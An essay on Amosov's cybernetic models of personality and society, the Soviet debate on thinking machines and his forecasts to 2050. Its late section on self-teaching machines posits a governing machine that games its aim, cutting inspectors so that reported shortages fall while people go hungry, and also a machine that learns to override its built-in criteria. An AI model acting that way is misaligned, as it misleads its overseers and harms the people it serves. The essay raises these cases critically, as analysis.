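# Nikolai Amosov's cybernetic models of society and his views on humanity's future

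## Amosov and his cybernetic model of the human being

Nikolai Mikhailovich Amosov (1913–2002), in Ukrainian Mykola Amosov, was a heart surgeon in Kyiv who also worked for about thirty years in cybernetics, the study of control and information processing in machines, living things and societies. He tried to describe the person, and then society, as systems whose behaviour a computer could calculate. He thought doctors, teachers and governments would make fewer mistakes if they could first test their decisions on such models.

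### A surgeon in cybernetics

Amosov trained as a mechanic, ran shifts at a power station in Arkhangelsk, and then studied for two degrees at the same time, one in medicine (1939) and one in engineering by correspondence (1940). He wanted to be a physiologist, but the only graduate place open was in surgery, so he became a surgeon and filled notebooks with hypotheses about the mechanisms of thinking. He spent the war as leading surgeon of a field hospital, became known for lung surgery afterwards, and moved to Kyiv in 1952. At a congress in Mexico in 1957 he saw a heart operation with a heart-lung machine, and because he could not buy one, he designed his own. Engineers and mathematicians joined the laboratory where his team practised with it, and the group grew into a department of biological cybernetics at the institute of the academician Viktor Glushkov.

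Sources disagree about how long he headed that department. *Меморіальний кабінет-музей академіка М.М. Амосова* (2024), the Amosov Institute's guide to his memorial museum, gives the dates as 1959 to 1990. *Амосов Микола Михайлович* (2024), from Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, lists him as head from 1960 to 1988 and then as adviser to the institute's directorate. The repository's dates are preferable because they separate the two posts, which the guide probably combines. Amosov himself dated the start of "our cybernetics" to 1958, but he meant the laboratory. The Institute of Cybernetics did not exist under that name until 1962, when it succeeded the Academy's Computing Center, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Institute of Cybernetics of the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine*.

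In the autobiography that opens a late collection of his popular writings, Amosov (2002), in *Энциклопедия Амосова. Алгоритм здоровья* (*Amosov's Encyclopedia: The Algorithm of Health*), listed five lines of research:

- the regulating systems of the body, from blood chemistry through the endocrine and nervous systems to the cerebral cortex
- the mechanisms of the mind, and artificial intelligence
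- psychology and models of personality
- sociology and models of society
- the global problems of humanity

Each line of research had its own group, which built computer models. The department produced about twenty dissertations and five monographs before most of the staff dispersed in the 1990s. Amosov wrote that outside surgery he looked more like a dilettante.

Amosov came to cybernetics at a good time. In the early 1950s Soviet journalists and philosophers denounced it as an American "reactionary pseudoscience". After Stalin's death in 1953 a few mathematicians and military scientists began working to rehabilitate it, and in 1955 the country's leading philosophical journal printed two articles in its defence. By 1961 the Communist Party was calling cybernetics one of the major tools for building a communist society. Scientists could now openly describe thought as information processing.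 The department's history, *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department*, describes Soviet scientists' reaction to Amosov's 1965 monograph, *Modeling of Thinking and of the Mind*, as "weakly aggressive", but no official rejection followed and work continued without interference. His seat in the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, apparently helped make his theories ideologically acceptable.

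The cybernetic work had mixed practical results. It began with an attempt to diagnose heart defects from punched cards, which was unsuccessful, according to the Amosov Institute's guide, apart from a standardised case history that saved doctors some labour. E. M. Kussul, who later took over the department, led the construction of TAIR, a three-wheeled robot that steered round people, trees and benches in the park beside Amosov's clinic. Amosov had at first objected strongly to this digression into hardware. Ukraine gave him and his team state prizes for biocybernetics in 1978 and 1997, and the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Amosov, Nikolai* (1984) lists him among the founders of the Ukrainian school of biological, medical and psychological cybernetics. But when he gave up surgery for cybernetics in 1982, Borys Paton, president of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences, told him he had lost his mind,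 since cybernetics involved more words than deeds, and Amosov returned to surgery within three months.

### System, program, model, level

The clearest short statement of Amosov's approach is his 88-page popular booklet *Моделирование сложных систем* (*Modelling of Complex Systems*) (Amosov, 1968). It starts from three things that keep people from being happy: illness, the difficulty of bringing up children, and social relations. Amosov attributes all three to people not knowing how to control complex systems, because such systems are too complicated for an unaided human brain to grasp.

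Amosov defines a *system* as a number of elements, alike or different, whose connections make them function as a whole. He uses the term *complex system* only for systems whose exact structure nobody can yet picture. In practice, these are systems "of the living type", such as a cell, an organism, a person or a society. What counts as an element depends on the model's purpose. A physiologist may treat the cell as the element of the body, while a sociologist treats the person as the element of society. Cells and people both have an intricate internal structure, but the modeller chooses to treat each element as a black box and consider only its inputs and outputs.

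A *program* is the order of actions by which a system passes from one state to another. The system's structure holds the program, and an outside influence starts it. Reflexes, instincts and moral habits are all programs in this sense. According to Amosov, the programs of living things look purposeful because species with poor programs died out through natural selection. He also insists that physics alone does not explain what complex systems do. When a man obeys a spoken order, his muscles move because of the information in the sequence of sound waves, not because of the waves' energy, and the order may even lead him to destroy himself.

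For Amosov, information always takes the form of a *model*, a system whose structure and function reflect those of another system. Photographs, electrocardiograms, verbal descriptions and patterns of linked neurons in the cortex are all models. To know a thing is to have a model of it in one's head. Every model simplifies its original and usually distorts it to some degree. Only a copy would be perfectly accurate, and he doubts that anyone could copy even a single cell.

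The loss of detail follows from the way brains and machines process signals, which he describes as a hierarchy of *levels* (his word is "storeys"). Suppose light excites four receptors, a, b, d and f. These excite two models on the second level, A, which stands for a and b, and B, which stands for d and f. A and B then excite a single model on the third level, α, which represents the whole picture. Each higher level represents more of the world in one unit; otherwise no memory would be large enough. But recognition in living systems is approximate. If five similar combinations on the second level can all excite α, nobody can tell from α which one occurred.

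Subjectivity enters at the same point, because identical signals can yield many different sets of higher models, depending on the standards of comparison. In a brain, those standards shift over time and with the state of the body, and feelings strengthen some of them at the expense of others. Amosov writes that an animal sees everything but recognises mainly what worries or interests it. Scientists are selective too, because they have to choose a level to start from. A model of the circulation in a patient with a faulty heart valve can ignore molecules without much harm, but a model of cancer that begins with organs is useless, since the disease arises in the molecular programs of cell division. Written theories add a further distortion, because a description "comes alive" only in a reader's brain, which adds the reader's subjectivity to the author's. Amosov wants working models that run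 by themselves on a computer mainly because they remove the reader's subjectivity, though the maker's remains.

### Three parts and three kinds of program

Amosov gives every complex system the same general plan, which in a person has three parts. Cognition takes in and processes information from the outside world. Action sends energy and information back out through the muscles. The third part is the inner sphere, which consists of the body and the organs that regulate it. He calls it "feelings" because feelings express its needs. Some feelings, such as hunger, arise in the body, while others, such as fear and anger, begin with the perception of something outside it.

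The parts constantly affect one another. A single image, say of an approaching dog, is connected to several possible movements, and current feelings determine which one follows by making it readier than the rest. Feelings also steer attention. Amosov supposes that the brain has a system of amplification and inhibition which at each moment strengthens the most important model and damps down the others. He calls this the first stage of consciousness. On this view, the subconscious is the processing that continues on the damped-down models in case one of them becomes important, not a separate region of the brain.

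Amosov classifies programs by whom they serve: "for oneself", "for kin" and "for the species". In a human being, these are the individual's own programs, those for continuing the family, and those that society imposes as a higher system. They often conflict, and different ones prevail at different periods of life. Amosov compares the person in society to a cell in the body. Cells, like all living systems, tend to multiply, but the organism's regulating systems restrain them. He adds that anyone studying such a system must quantify the conflicts between its programs as well as describe them, a requirement that also poses a problem for his own model.

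People differ from other animals mainly in how far training can reshape them. In an animal without a cortex, all the models and connections are inborn, and experience only exercises them. A cortex can form new ones because the connections between its cells strengthen with use and weaken without it. The human cortex has much more of this capacity, and it also controls movement directly. Amosov argues that persistent training gave it the ability to suppress the instincts of the older parts of the brain as well as to obey them.

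His diagram of the process has two competing paths. A situation naturally prompts an act that a bodily feeling supports, such as eating when hungry. Long upbringing strengthens a path to a different act, which society needs but which brings the individual no biological benefit, such as leaving the food for someone else. The trained path then inhibits the natural feeling and excites an instilled one, such as duty. In this model, upbringing changes what people find pleasant and unpleasant, as well as restraining them from doing what they want. Amosov thinks instilled feelings can even disturb bodily processes so much that they lose all biological usefulness. Words have a similar power. Talk of hell, which nobody has seen, can move people as strongly as things they have seen, or more strongly.

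To this ability of the cortex Amosov attributes the very possibility of society. The claim needs some narrowing. Bees and ants also live in systems whose members cannot survive or reproduce apart, as he says himself, and they manage it on rigid programs with hardly any upbringing. His argument is better suited to societies of the human kind, whose members keep strong programs of their own and can invent new ways of living together. Nor did he think that upbringing always wins. How a person acts depends on how strained the instincts are, which varies with biological and economic conditions, and on how firmly training has fixed the moral programs.

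### How a person chooses

Amosov describes decision-making as a sequence. First, the person recognises a situation when sensory input matches a model in memory. The recognised situation then affects the "I" and stirs several feelings at once, some belonging to instincts and others to programs from society. Each feeling may suggest a different act, and these acts may be incompatible.

In Amosov's model, a person choosing how to act first imagines the possible acts and rates each by the feelings it would bring, comparing the pleasant with the unpleasant and keeping the result in memory. The brain also contains models of other people, usually those closest to the person, and of what they feel. Amosov labels these people "not-I-1", "not-I-2" and so on. Their imagined feelings produce pleasant or unpleasant feelings in the person choosing, who also considers the acts from their point of view.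 The person then carries out the act expected to excite a "centre of the pleasant" most and a "centre of the unpleasant" least. All this can happen consciously or without the person noticing.

During the act, the person receives feedback from the muscles and joints, from sensory perception of the object, and from their own feelings. If the results depart from the plan, the person tries harder, changes the plan or stops. The completed act stays in memory and influences later choices.

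Amosov gives no formula, and his rule is incomplete because the act expected to bring the most pleasure may also bring the most distress. The simplest fix is to subtract the expected distress from the expected pleasure. The following example uses invented numbers, not Amosov's. A nurse is about to go home to her daughter when an emergency patient arrives. She can leave, stay all night, or stay until a colleague comes. Each cell of the table shows pleasant minus unpleasant feeling on a scale from 0 to 10. The figures for the daughter and the patient are the nurse's guesses at what they would feel, and they count half in the total because she feels these things only at second hand.

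| Act | Nurse | Daughter | Patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go home | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 − 0 = 6 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 1 + 3 − 4 = 0 |
| Stay all night | 5 − 7 = −2 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 9 − 0 = 9 | −2 − 2.5 + 4.5 = 0 |
| Stay until a colleague comes | 4 − 4 = 0 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 0 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 2 |

She stays until a colleague comes. Going home would give her 5 points of unpleasantness, mostly from guilt, which is an instilled feeling. Without those points, going home would total 5 and she would leave. If the colleague is late and the daughter calls in tears, the daughter's unpleasant feeling rises from 3 to 9, the total for waiting drops to −1, and the nurse has to reconsider.

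The example shows that choices in the model need not be purely selfish. People weigh every option by their own pleasure and displeasure, but the feelings of others and feelings instilled by upbringing can outweigh comfort and even safety.

### Can anyone test it?

Changing the numbers in the same example can produce any result. If the patient counts for a fifth instead of a half, going home scores 2.4 and waiting scores 0.5, so the nurse goes home. If the patient still counts for a half but a stricter upbringing raises her satisfaction in a night of duty from 5 to 9, staying all night scores highest, at 4. Whatever she does, an observer who fills in the numbers afterwards can show that she did what promised her the best balance of feelings. The observer can attribute self-sacrifice to a strong sense of duty and running away to a weak one. No act could count against the model unless someone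 measured the strength of her feelings separately from the act they are supposed to explain.

Amosov does not raise this objection in the booklet, but he begins to answer it. He says a usable model needs a *characteristic* for each element, the quantitative relation between what acts on the element and how the element responds, and that characteristics must come from experiments. The investigator first defines the act under study, lists the influences on it and separates the essential from the minor. The investigator then runs trials, varying and measuring the essential influences while keeping the minor ones constant. The main requirement is that the same conditions give the same results, which shows that the list of essential influences is complete. If the results differ, the investigator looks for a missing influence or changes the conditions so that one trial does not affect the next.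 If that fails too, statistics can still yield a rule of probability, but Amosov takes this as a sign that the hypothesis has left out something important. The main series of experiments comes only after these trials and produces equations, curves or tables.

For the nurse, that would mean establishing in some situations how much guilt, fatigue and other people's distress influence her, then using those same values to predict what she will do in other situations. A wrong prediction would count against the model. Amosov never describes such an experiment on feelings. He says only that the general order of research is about the same in biology and sociology. But his own theory implies that a person is harder to test repeatedly than a heart, which can recover between trials. Every completed act stays in memory and trains the connections that led to it, so a person who faces the same choice again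 is no longer quite the same, and the experimenter cannot undo that learning.

Parts of the model are easier to check. If upbringing instils new feelings and not just a fear of punishment, people should keep to what they have learned even when nobody is watching and they cannot be punished. Researchers could test this without putting a number on every feeling. Such a finding would support Amosov's account of upbringing, but it would not show whether people choose by adding up pleasant and unpleasant expectations.

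Amosov wrote in 1968 that science had no quantitative characteristics of living things. Physiologists and psychologists had accumulated facts and theories, but these were qualitative and mostly contradicted one another, and biologists ran their experiments too loosely for anyone to derive such characteristics from the results. He thought the experimental work on cells, organs and people would have to start again with better equipment and would take decades.

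Amosov did not want to wait that long. He proposed that specialists meanwhile build *heuristic models*, in which they would set the missing characteristics by experience and intuition, run the model, compare it with the real system and gradually correct their guesses. He called such a model a modern form of hypothesis, which is fair, and building one forces its makers to write their assumptions down as numbers. With the model of choice, though, this procedure has a problem similar to the one in the nurse example. A modeller who adjusts the strengths of the nurse's feelings after every wrong answer will end up with a model that fits everything she has done so far, but will still have to find out whether it can predict what she does next.

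## Modelling society and choosing how to govern it

Amosov ranked society as the most complex of all systems because it adds the variety of people to the variety of cells in a body and molecules in a cell. Before modelling it, he had to define when a group counts as a system, since animals, for example, sometimes form a pack and then scatter when conditions change. In his 1968 booklet, he proposed that a group has become a system when its members cannot live and reproduce outside it. He added that a new system has its own programs, which differ from those of its members. A factory with a division of labour is therefore a system, while a cooperative of craftsmen who each do a whole job is not.

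The factory fails the strict test because a worker who leaves it can find another job and raise a family. It does, however, have a program that no single worker carries out. The test fits a whole society better, since a city cut off from its farmers would starve. Amosov therefore thought society became a system only when people began to divide labour and power and to accumulate things. Writing then strengthened the ties between people by letting them communicate over longer distances and times. Different languages kept tribes apart, but exchanging tools, which were useful to anyone, helped them combine into states. He thought humanity was not yet a single system because the ties within states were still stronger than those between them.

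### The scheme of society

Amosov divides society into subsystems: the economy, politics and ideology, art, education, science and the state. Everyone takes part in all of them, as a producer in some and a consumer in others. Each subsystem consists of people and the natural resources, machines and books they use. Society has "receptors" and "effectors" like an animal's, namely the diplomats and armies that deal with other states.

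He also draws society as a network of organisations spread over a map. His diagram shows three organisations, each with chiefs, administrators and workers, and uses different lines for written information, spoken information and things. The information in this network depends on the content of the words and the program they set off in the person who receives them, so counting words would not measure it. That program may be an instinct or an instilled feeling such as conscience or duty.

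The elements of the network are "generalised" people, one for each social group, so one typical worker represents all workers. The modeller needs to describe how each one's behaviour responds to physical, economic and moral influences. These descriptions apply a much simplified form of Amosov's account of individual choice to the model of society. He thought a working model of this kind could include class structure, ideology, and conflicts between classes and nations.

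Amosov wanted psychology in the model because he thought a theory based on social structures alone would not behave like a real society. A theorist can pass such a theory off as absolute truth as long as it is purely verbal, but a detailed comparison with a real society will show the difference. Sometimes a correcting coefficient is enough to fix it, but sometimes the theorist has to go down a level and model people's minds. Amosov names no theory here, but Soviet readers in 1968 could easily have thought of official Marxism.

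Decades later, in his 2002 *Encyclopedia*, he made much the same complaint, that existing models of society are almost entirely economic and that their forecasts are of limited value because they omit psychology and ideology. He writes that a model of a person should include circumstances such as age, education and income, as well as character, abilities, needs and beliefs, but that a model of society can be less detailed. For example, he uses only three grades for strength of character, and assumes that fatigue holds back a strong person a third as much as a weak one. He concedes that choosing such weights and scales makes the model highly subjective.

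### From diagram to calculation

The 1968 booklet sets out a procedure that is the same for a body and for a society:

1. Decide what the model is for, and whether it concerns fast or slow changes.
2. Choose the level to start from, which in sociology may be the person, the workplace or a whole social group. It should be the level where the main regularities lie.
3. Draw a diagram of the elements and the connections between them, including feedback.
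4. List the essential inputs and outputs of each element, setting aside for the time being those that nobody can measure.
5. Find each element's characteristics, or guess them if the model is heuristic.
6. Look for steady states, in which all the inputs and outputs balance under constant outside conditions.
7. Start from a steady state, change something outside the system, and calculate what happens over time.

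Each element needs a static and a dynamic characteristic. The static characteristic is an algebraic equation that gives the output at which the element settles if its inputs stay constant. The dynamic characteristic is a differential equation that describes how the output changes before it settles. The modeller cannot solve a large set of differential equations exactly, since most of them are rough guesses anyway, and instead divides time into short intervals and assumes that nothing changes within each one. Amosov advises keeping the interval no longer than the delay with which the elements respond, because a longer interval would remove feedback from the calculation.

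A small example shows how this works, with invented numbers that are not Amosov's. Suppose a country consists of farmers and factory workers. Farmers grow more food when they can buy more manufactured goods, and workers make more goods when they have more food. The static characteristics are:

- food = 40 + 0.6 × goods that reach the farmers
- goods = 20 + 0.8 × food

If all the goods reach the farmers, both equations balance when food and goods are each 100. The assumed dynamic characteristic is that every half-year each group moves halfway from its present output to the output its static characteristic gives. The government then starts taking 20 units of goods for the army.

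In the first half-year the farmers receive 80 units of goods instead of 100. Their static characteristic gives 40 + 48 = 88, so they move halfway from 100 to 88 and produce 94 units of food. The workers still have 100 units of food and keep making 100 units of goods. In the second half-year the farmers move halfway from 94 to 88 and produce 91. The workers now have only 94 units of food, for which their characteristic gives 95.2, so they move halfway from 100 to 95.2 and make 97.6.

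| | Before the levy | After 6 months | After 12 months | New steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 100 | 94 | 91 | about 77 |
| Goods, including the army's | 100 | 100 | 97.6 | about 82 |

The final loss is much larger than the first year suggests, because each group's cut leads the other to cut further. Someone reasoning in words might guess the direction but would struggle to guess the size. The example also shows why Amosov wanted short intervals. A single year-long step, in which the farmers cover three quarters of the gap, also brings food down to 91, but it leaves goods at 100 because the calculation holds the workers' food constant all year.

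The whole result depends on the guess of 0.6. Another expert might believe that farmers who get fewer goods will work harder to keep up their standard of living, and might write food = 130 − 0.3 × goods. Both models balance at 100 and 100, so comparing them with the country before the levy would not show which is better. But in the second model, food rises to 103 after six months and 104.5 after a year, so a ruler who wants the levy could hire the second expert to support it.

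Amosov knew about this danger. He warns people to treat the results with caution as long as the characteristics are very approximate and the structure reflects the modeller's own approach. But his procedure makes the problem worse in one respect, because he tells the modeller to correct the diagram and the characteristics, or to look for a missing factor, if the model will not settle into a steady state. Because the numbers were guesses in the first place, this is not difficult with heuristic models, as he himself remarks.

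He also says that characteristics hold only within a normal range of loads. When an experimenter overloads an organ, repeated trials stop giving the same curve. If societies behave the same way, a characteristic estimated in quiet years may be of little use in a famine or a war, when a government would need the model most.

One way to restrain the modeller is to rely more on data when choosing a model. In *Долгосрочное прогнозирование и управление сложными системами* (*Long-Term Forecasting and Control of Complex Systems*), published in Kyiv, Ivakhnenko (1975) proposed making a model gradually more complex and keeping the version with the lowest value of a "selection criterion". One such criterion, regularity, is usually the error on data not used to fit the model. Applied to the farmers, it would favour whichever expert better predicted years that neither had seen. But this requires data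 from many comparable years, and big changes in a society's organisation are rare.

### The department's own models

It is hard to establish how far Amosov's department got with modelling society. His autobiography mentions the department's computer models of society but does not describe their design. Paniotto's *Амосов и моделирование социальных процессов* (*Amosov and the Modelling of Social Processes*, 2014) covers Amosov's part in developing such modelling in Ukraine, and its abstract notes that few people know about his work in sociology. Neither the autobiography nor the abstract gives numerical results, which are also hard to find elsewhere.

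In 1968 Amosov thought a detailed model of society was still impossible because the necessary characteristics were missing and computers were too slow. He estimated that the calculations for a model with a few thousand elements would take so long that the results would lose their value. Whatever the department built must therefore have come later or been much simpler than his scheme.

### Governing with feedback

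For Amosov, control means acting on a system to move it from one state to another. The controller needs models of the present and desired states, and some idea of how different actions will change the system. For a society, all three are poor. Rough control still often works, because a complex system corrects small errors by itself. A doctor who treats a patient more or less correctly, for example, can rely on the body to do the rest. But when the patient is gravely ill and the body's regulation is failing, the doctor's errors begin to matter. Amosov says the same of other complex systems.

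Control also depends on feedback, which can be too weak or too strong. A government with no feedback carries out its programme whatever the results. In the levy example, it would keep taking goods while food fell from 100 to 77. If feedback is too strong, the government panics at the first drop, to 94, and changes its policy every season, so no policy lasts long enough to work. Amosov recommends keeping to a plan until the results differ from expectations by a set amount, and having alternatives ready. He adds that there are always many ways to move a complex system from one state to another, so nobody should declare the chosen way the only possible one.

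Another difficulty is that rulers are part of the society they control, so their view of the present depends on their position in it. Advisers who think alike have similar models in their heads, so their agreement may mean very little. The desired future is vague and changes as people work towards it, and the people carrying out the plan change too. Amosov was most worried about ideas that grow stronger simply because people keep acting on them. If feedback is weak, this can distort the whole picture of the present and the future. He says the same process in an individual ends in mental illness.

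He hoped that computer models would help here. Machines are also limited and subjective, but at least they would not get carried away. He had doubts even about that, because a complex model has to learn and so changes its original programs. A simpler problem is that the people who supply a government's model with figures and goals usually work for that government, and some will have good reasons to please it. Amosov notes in passing that the goal of government is sometimes only the rulers' pleasure.

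### Glushkov's plan for the economy

As an example of governing with a model, Amosov used a proposal by Viktor Glushkov, whose institute housed Amosov's department. In *Soviet Cybernetics*, Flores (2022) identifies Glushkov as the designer of OGAS, a proposed nationwide computer system for managing the Soviet economy. In Amosov's account, planners first use a special model to work out the best plan, in more or less detail. They then carry it out, receive regular reports on its progress, and correct it from time to time to keep certain criteria, such as the supply of goods to the population, within set limits.

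Amosov compares this with running a heart-lung machine while cooling a patient for a complicated operation. The doctors test each step on a model of the patient before carrying it out, then correct the model based on the patient's response. The comparison makes the principle clear but understates the planners' difficulty. A surgeon can read the patient's temperature from a thermometer, but a planner depends on reports from factory managers, who know that their superiors will judge them by those reports.

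Amosov himself raises the objection that human creativity makes it impossible to plan an economy many years ahead. Over several years, people invent things that change the technology of production, and developments in art, science and ideology change what they want. He does not think this discredits the method. Long-term forecasts lose value, but he argues that control will always be close to the best possible if planners correct the model in time.

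This is a good answer for decisions that planners can quickly reverse, such as how many shoes to make next year. It is weaker for a dam or a new city, because the concrete is already in place by the time the model needs correcting.

### Which society is best?

Amosov wanted to use models to choose a social order, not just to run an existing economy. This was a bold proposal to publish in a one-party state that had already chosen its social order. He suggested that researchers choose criteria for judging societies, build heuristic models of different social orders, calculate how each would behave under various conditions, and recommend the best. If the evidence was convincing, he thought the country should be rebuilt to match. The reformers would model the transition before starting it and correct the model as they went.

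He proposed three criteria: the greatest happiness of the citizens, stability (meaning lasting well-being), and capacity for progress. He called happiness a vague concept that only psychological, physiological and sociological research could make precise. Such research would show how outside influences affect people's work for society and for themselves, their rest, their laziness, the satisfaction of their needs, and finally the sum of their pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

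Even perfect measurements would not determine how much each criterion should count. Suppose one social order scores 8 for happiness and 3 for progress, while another scores 5 and 7, and they are equally stable. The second scores higher with equal weights, 12 to 11, but the first scores higher if happiness counts double, 19 to 17. No model can determine which weights are right, or whether a large gain for most citizens makes up for the misery of a few. Amosov admitted that choosing the criteria was difficult and offered his own list only as a suggestion, but he treated the choice mainly as a matter for research.

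If training can change what people find pleasant, as Amosov's theory of upbringing holds, a government can raise the happiness score by teaching citizens to enjoy what it already gives them. Amosov wanted models of society to account for how far upbringing can change people, so a government using a model built to his specification might well choose this as the cheapest policy. Anyone who objects to this needs a further criterion, such as freedom, that does not depend on how content people feel.

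The other two criteria, stability and capacity for progress, conflict with what Amosov says about forecasting. Both concern the distant future, where he says models are least reliable. Progress is especially hard to predict because it comes from creativity, which makes long forecasts fail. Planners can correct a production plan every few months, but a country cannot keep changing its social order until it finds the best one. Amosov himself later recalled in the *Encyclopedia* that socialism had seemed the more stable system, until a little freedom under Gorbachev brought it down in two or three years.

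Amosov recognised part of this in 1968, when he conceded that no model could foresee a fundamentally new discovery, such as a means of controlling emotions. He replied that such discoveries are fairly rare and that the question of the best society will matter at any level of science. This is a reason to keep asking the question, but it does not make the forecasts more reliable.

By 2002 Amosov had lowered his expectations. He wrote that it would be good for a politician to have a model of society, "but this is impossible". He said new office-holders had no means of building a quantitative model of the country or district they were to run, and he doubted they had the intellect for it. He still thought they should have a qualitative model in their heads, and that ideally a country's administration would have a proper model of the country.

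## Intelligent machines and the future of humanity

Amosov wanted governments to use his models as tools, with people deciding what to do with the results. But in his 1968 booklet he also considered machines that might one day form a system of their own. He ends his account of how complex systems developed with a table of four classes, the last of which is hypothetical.

| Class | Structure | Code for information | New quality |
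|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | Rigid, made of proteins and other complex molecules | Chemical | Variation through mutation |
| Organism with a cerebral cortex | Rigid, made of cells | Chemical signals and nerve impulses, with movements as an outward code | Limited self-organisation through learned connections in the cortex |
| Human society | Flexible, made of people, models and things | Models and things | Extensive self-organisation through creativity and the making of things |
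| System of "machines" | Flexible without limit, made of artificial elements | Various codes | Unlimited self-organisation and spread |

*Self-organisation* is a system's ability to change its own structure and programs, and it increases from cells to animals with a cortex to people. Cells change their programs mainly by mutation, and natural selection keeps the changes that work. An animal with a cortex can learn during its lifetime, but it cannot rebuild its body. People can also invent things, including new relations between people, and society changes if others adopt these inventions. Amosov adds that an imaginary model is as durable in the cortex as a model of something real, which is why creativity produces myths as well as progress.

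In Amosov's view, people still limit society because their biology is unlikely to change quickly. A system of machines would presumably escape this limit by replacing its own parts.

Amosov thinks such a system is possible because a program does not depend on one particular material. Life, in his view, is a set of complex programs that happen to run in systems built mainly of protein. Engineers could conceivably build artificial systems with the same programs of movement, growth and adaptation. Amosov argues only that this is possible. He writes that the passage from one class to the next was gradual, and that the last class may never come about.

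Other Soviet writers debated the same question that year. In their foreword to the Moscow essay collection *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*, Berg, Kol’man and Pekelis (1968) insist that machines, even those that write their own programs or reproduce themselves, do intellectual work only because people designed them for a specific purpose. They also consider it meaningless to speak of intelligence outside society. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, writing in the same collection, is closer to Amosov. He argues that if we define life and thought by what a system does, we must accept that artificial living and thinking beings are possible in principle, although popular books exaggerate what cybernetics has achieved so far.

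The editors are right that a machine's first purpose comes from its designers, but the machine may no longer serve that purpose after it has rewritten its programs many times. Their point about society is also weaker against Amosov's fourth class, a system of machines that could exchange information with one another.

### How a model could exceed its makers

If knowledge consists of models in the head, its accuracy depends partly on how much modelling capacity the knower has compared with the complexity of the object. A brain has a limited number of elements and connections, and Amosov thinks it cannot run a complex working model at all.

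Scientists deal with this by dividing the work. Each studies and describes one part of a system, but only "some genius" could combine all the descriptions in a single brain. With computers, each specialist can write a partial model as a program, and someone can join the programs, although Amosov admitted that this is not easy either. He thought the combined model could be "smarter" than all its makers put together. He meant that it could reveal qualitatively new phenomena that none of them had noticed, because none of them could run such a complex model in their head.

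A medical example with invented numbers shows what he had in mind. A heart specialist knows that each extra litre of fluid in a patient's body lowers the heart's output by 0.4 litres a minute. A kidney specialist knows that each time the heart's output falls by 1 litre a minute, the kidneys retain 2 more litres of fluid. Suppose the output drops by 0.2 litres a minute. The kidneys retain 0.4 litres, which lowers the output by a further 0.16, and so on. Each drop is 0.8 times the one before, so the total drop is 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 1 litre a minute, five times the original. If the kidneys retained 3 litres instead of 2, each drop would be 1.2 times the one before, and the patient would keep getting worse. Finding the threshold between these two outcomes requires both specialists' figures.

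Two doctors could work this out by hand, but not for a few thousand elements. The example also shows a danger in joining partial models. If the kidney specialist's figure is 10 per cent too low and should be 2.2, the total drop is about 1.7 litres instead of 1. A small error in one part becomes a large error in the whole, and in a big model nobody may know which part it came from.

Later in the booklet Amosov defines "smarter" differently, as having more models and more of the high levels that carry general meaning. By either definition, a machine could be smarter than its makers without wanting anything. The "artificial intelligence" he hoped for in 1968 was of this kind. It would reproduce the way the brain processes meaning, but without emotions or programs of creativity or will. Its main use would be to do much of the processing of the rapidly growing scientific literature. People would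 still have to supply the facts, since models only process what experiments provide.

Amosov made a bolder prediction a few years later in *Modeling of intelligence* (1974). He wrote that researchers would be able to build models "isomorphic to the algorithmic structure of human intelligence" in the fairly near future, meaning that the models would go through the same steps, connected in the same way. He believed that these models would ultimately surpass human intelligence and that artificial intelligence could greatly accelerate science. His 2002 *Encyclopedia* offers a reason why a model that follows the same steps as a person might do better. He writes there that the enormous speed of electronic elements can make up for the complexity of the natural mind, and that engineers need not repeat the brain's biological structures.

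The machines his department built were much more modest. TAIR, the robot that steered round park benches, ran on a network of transistor circuits joined by resistors. According to *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department*, the trials showed that such a network could control a robot by itself, but that dealing with natural surroundings was complicated and would require trainable networks. In 1979 the department built another prototype, MALYSH, to study robots of this kind.

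### Machines that teach themselves

The need to learn also made Amosov doubt that machines in government would be less easily carried away than rulers, because learning changes a machine's original programs. His whole answer to this problem is "But one can regulate it." He does not say what the rules would restrict or who would enforce them.

The simplest rule would be to let the machine learn only during a trial period. Its programs would then stay fixed, but the model would slowly go out of date, and Amosov's method of control depends on correcting the model in time.

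Another rule would let the machine learn about the world but forbid it to change its aim. This is better but does not solve the problem. Suppose a machine distributes grain and inspectors among the provinces, with the fixed aim of keeping reported shortages low. In one province, ten inspectors report 50 shortages a month, but five would report only 25. The machine can learn to halve the reported shortages there by removing five inspectors, without sending more grain. People are still hungry, even though the machine's aim has not changed. A fixed aim is also a problem because, as Amosov points out about control in general, the criteria for governing a complex enough system do not stay constant. Somebody would have to update the machine's aim, and that person could be carried away too.

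Officials could also approve every change the machine makes to itself. That would work if the changes were few and easy to understand. But Amosov wanted the machine because nobody could grasp the whole model at once, so officials would often have to judge a change by its results. This is reasonable when they can soon reverse the decision, but much riskier when they cannot. His answer therefore shows that designers can limit what a machine learns, but not whether a machine limited enough to be safe would still be good enough to govern.

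By 2002 Amosov no longer thought machines had an advantage here. The *Encyclopedia* lists three defects of "any mind": it is limited, subjective and liable to be carried away. He attributes the last defect to self-organisation, so a machine that learns must have that defect too.

By then he also thought that a large self-organising network would act sensibly only if it had basic structures like the subcortex, the older part of the brain beneath the cortex. These structures would contain the criteria that drive everything else, and he thought they would be very difficult to build. But if training can teach the human cortex to suppress instincts, as Amosov believed, a machine of similar design might also learn to override its built-in criteria.

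### The world to 2050

In the *Encyclopedia*, Amosov's hopes for machines depend on what he thought people could manage without them. He grouped the world's countries by wealth and rate of development and used United Nations and World Bank statistics to make rough projections to about 2050.

Amosov expected the population to reach 10 billion and births to fall below deaths by the middle or end of the century, mainly because education was spreading even in the poorest countries and reducing the number of children people had. World output would grow 3.3 times, but consumption of energy and materials would grow by only 40 per cent, so each unit of output would need about 42 per cent of what it had needed before. As evidence, he noted that world steel production and energy use had not grown in the previous decade, because savings in rich countries had offset growth in poor ones. He conceded that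 this could not last long, since most of the poor countries' industrial growth was still to come.

Amosov's reasoning about the climate is much weaker. He argues that a 40 per cent increase in energy use cannot warm the atmosphere significantly, as if the danger came from the heat that engines and power stations give off. Burning fuel warms the planet mainly because it adds carbon dioxide, which traps heat from the sun. Amosov expected total harmful emissions to double and cites figures for the growth of carbon dioxide emissions in developing countries, so he had the information to reach a different conclusion.

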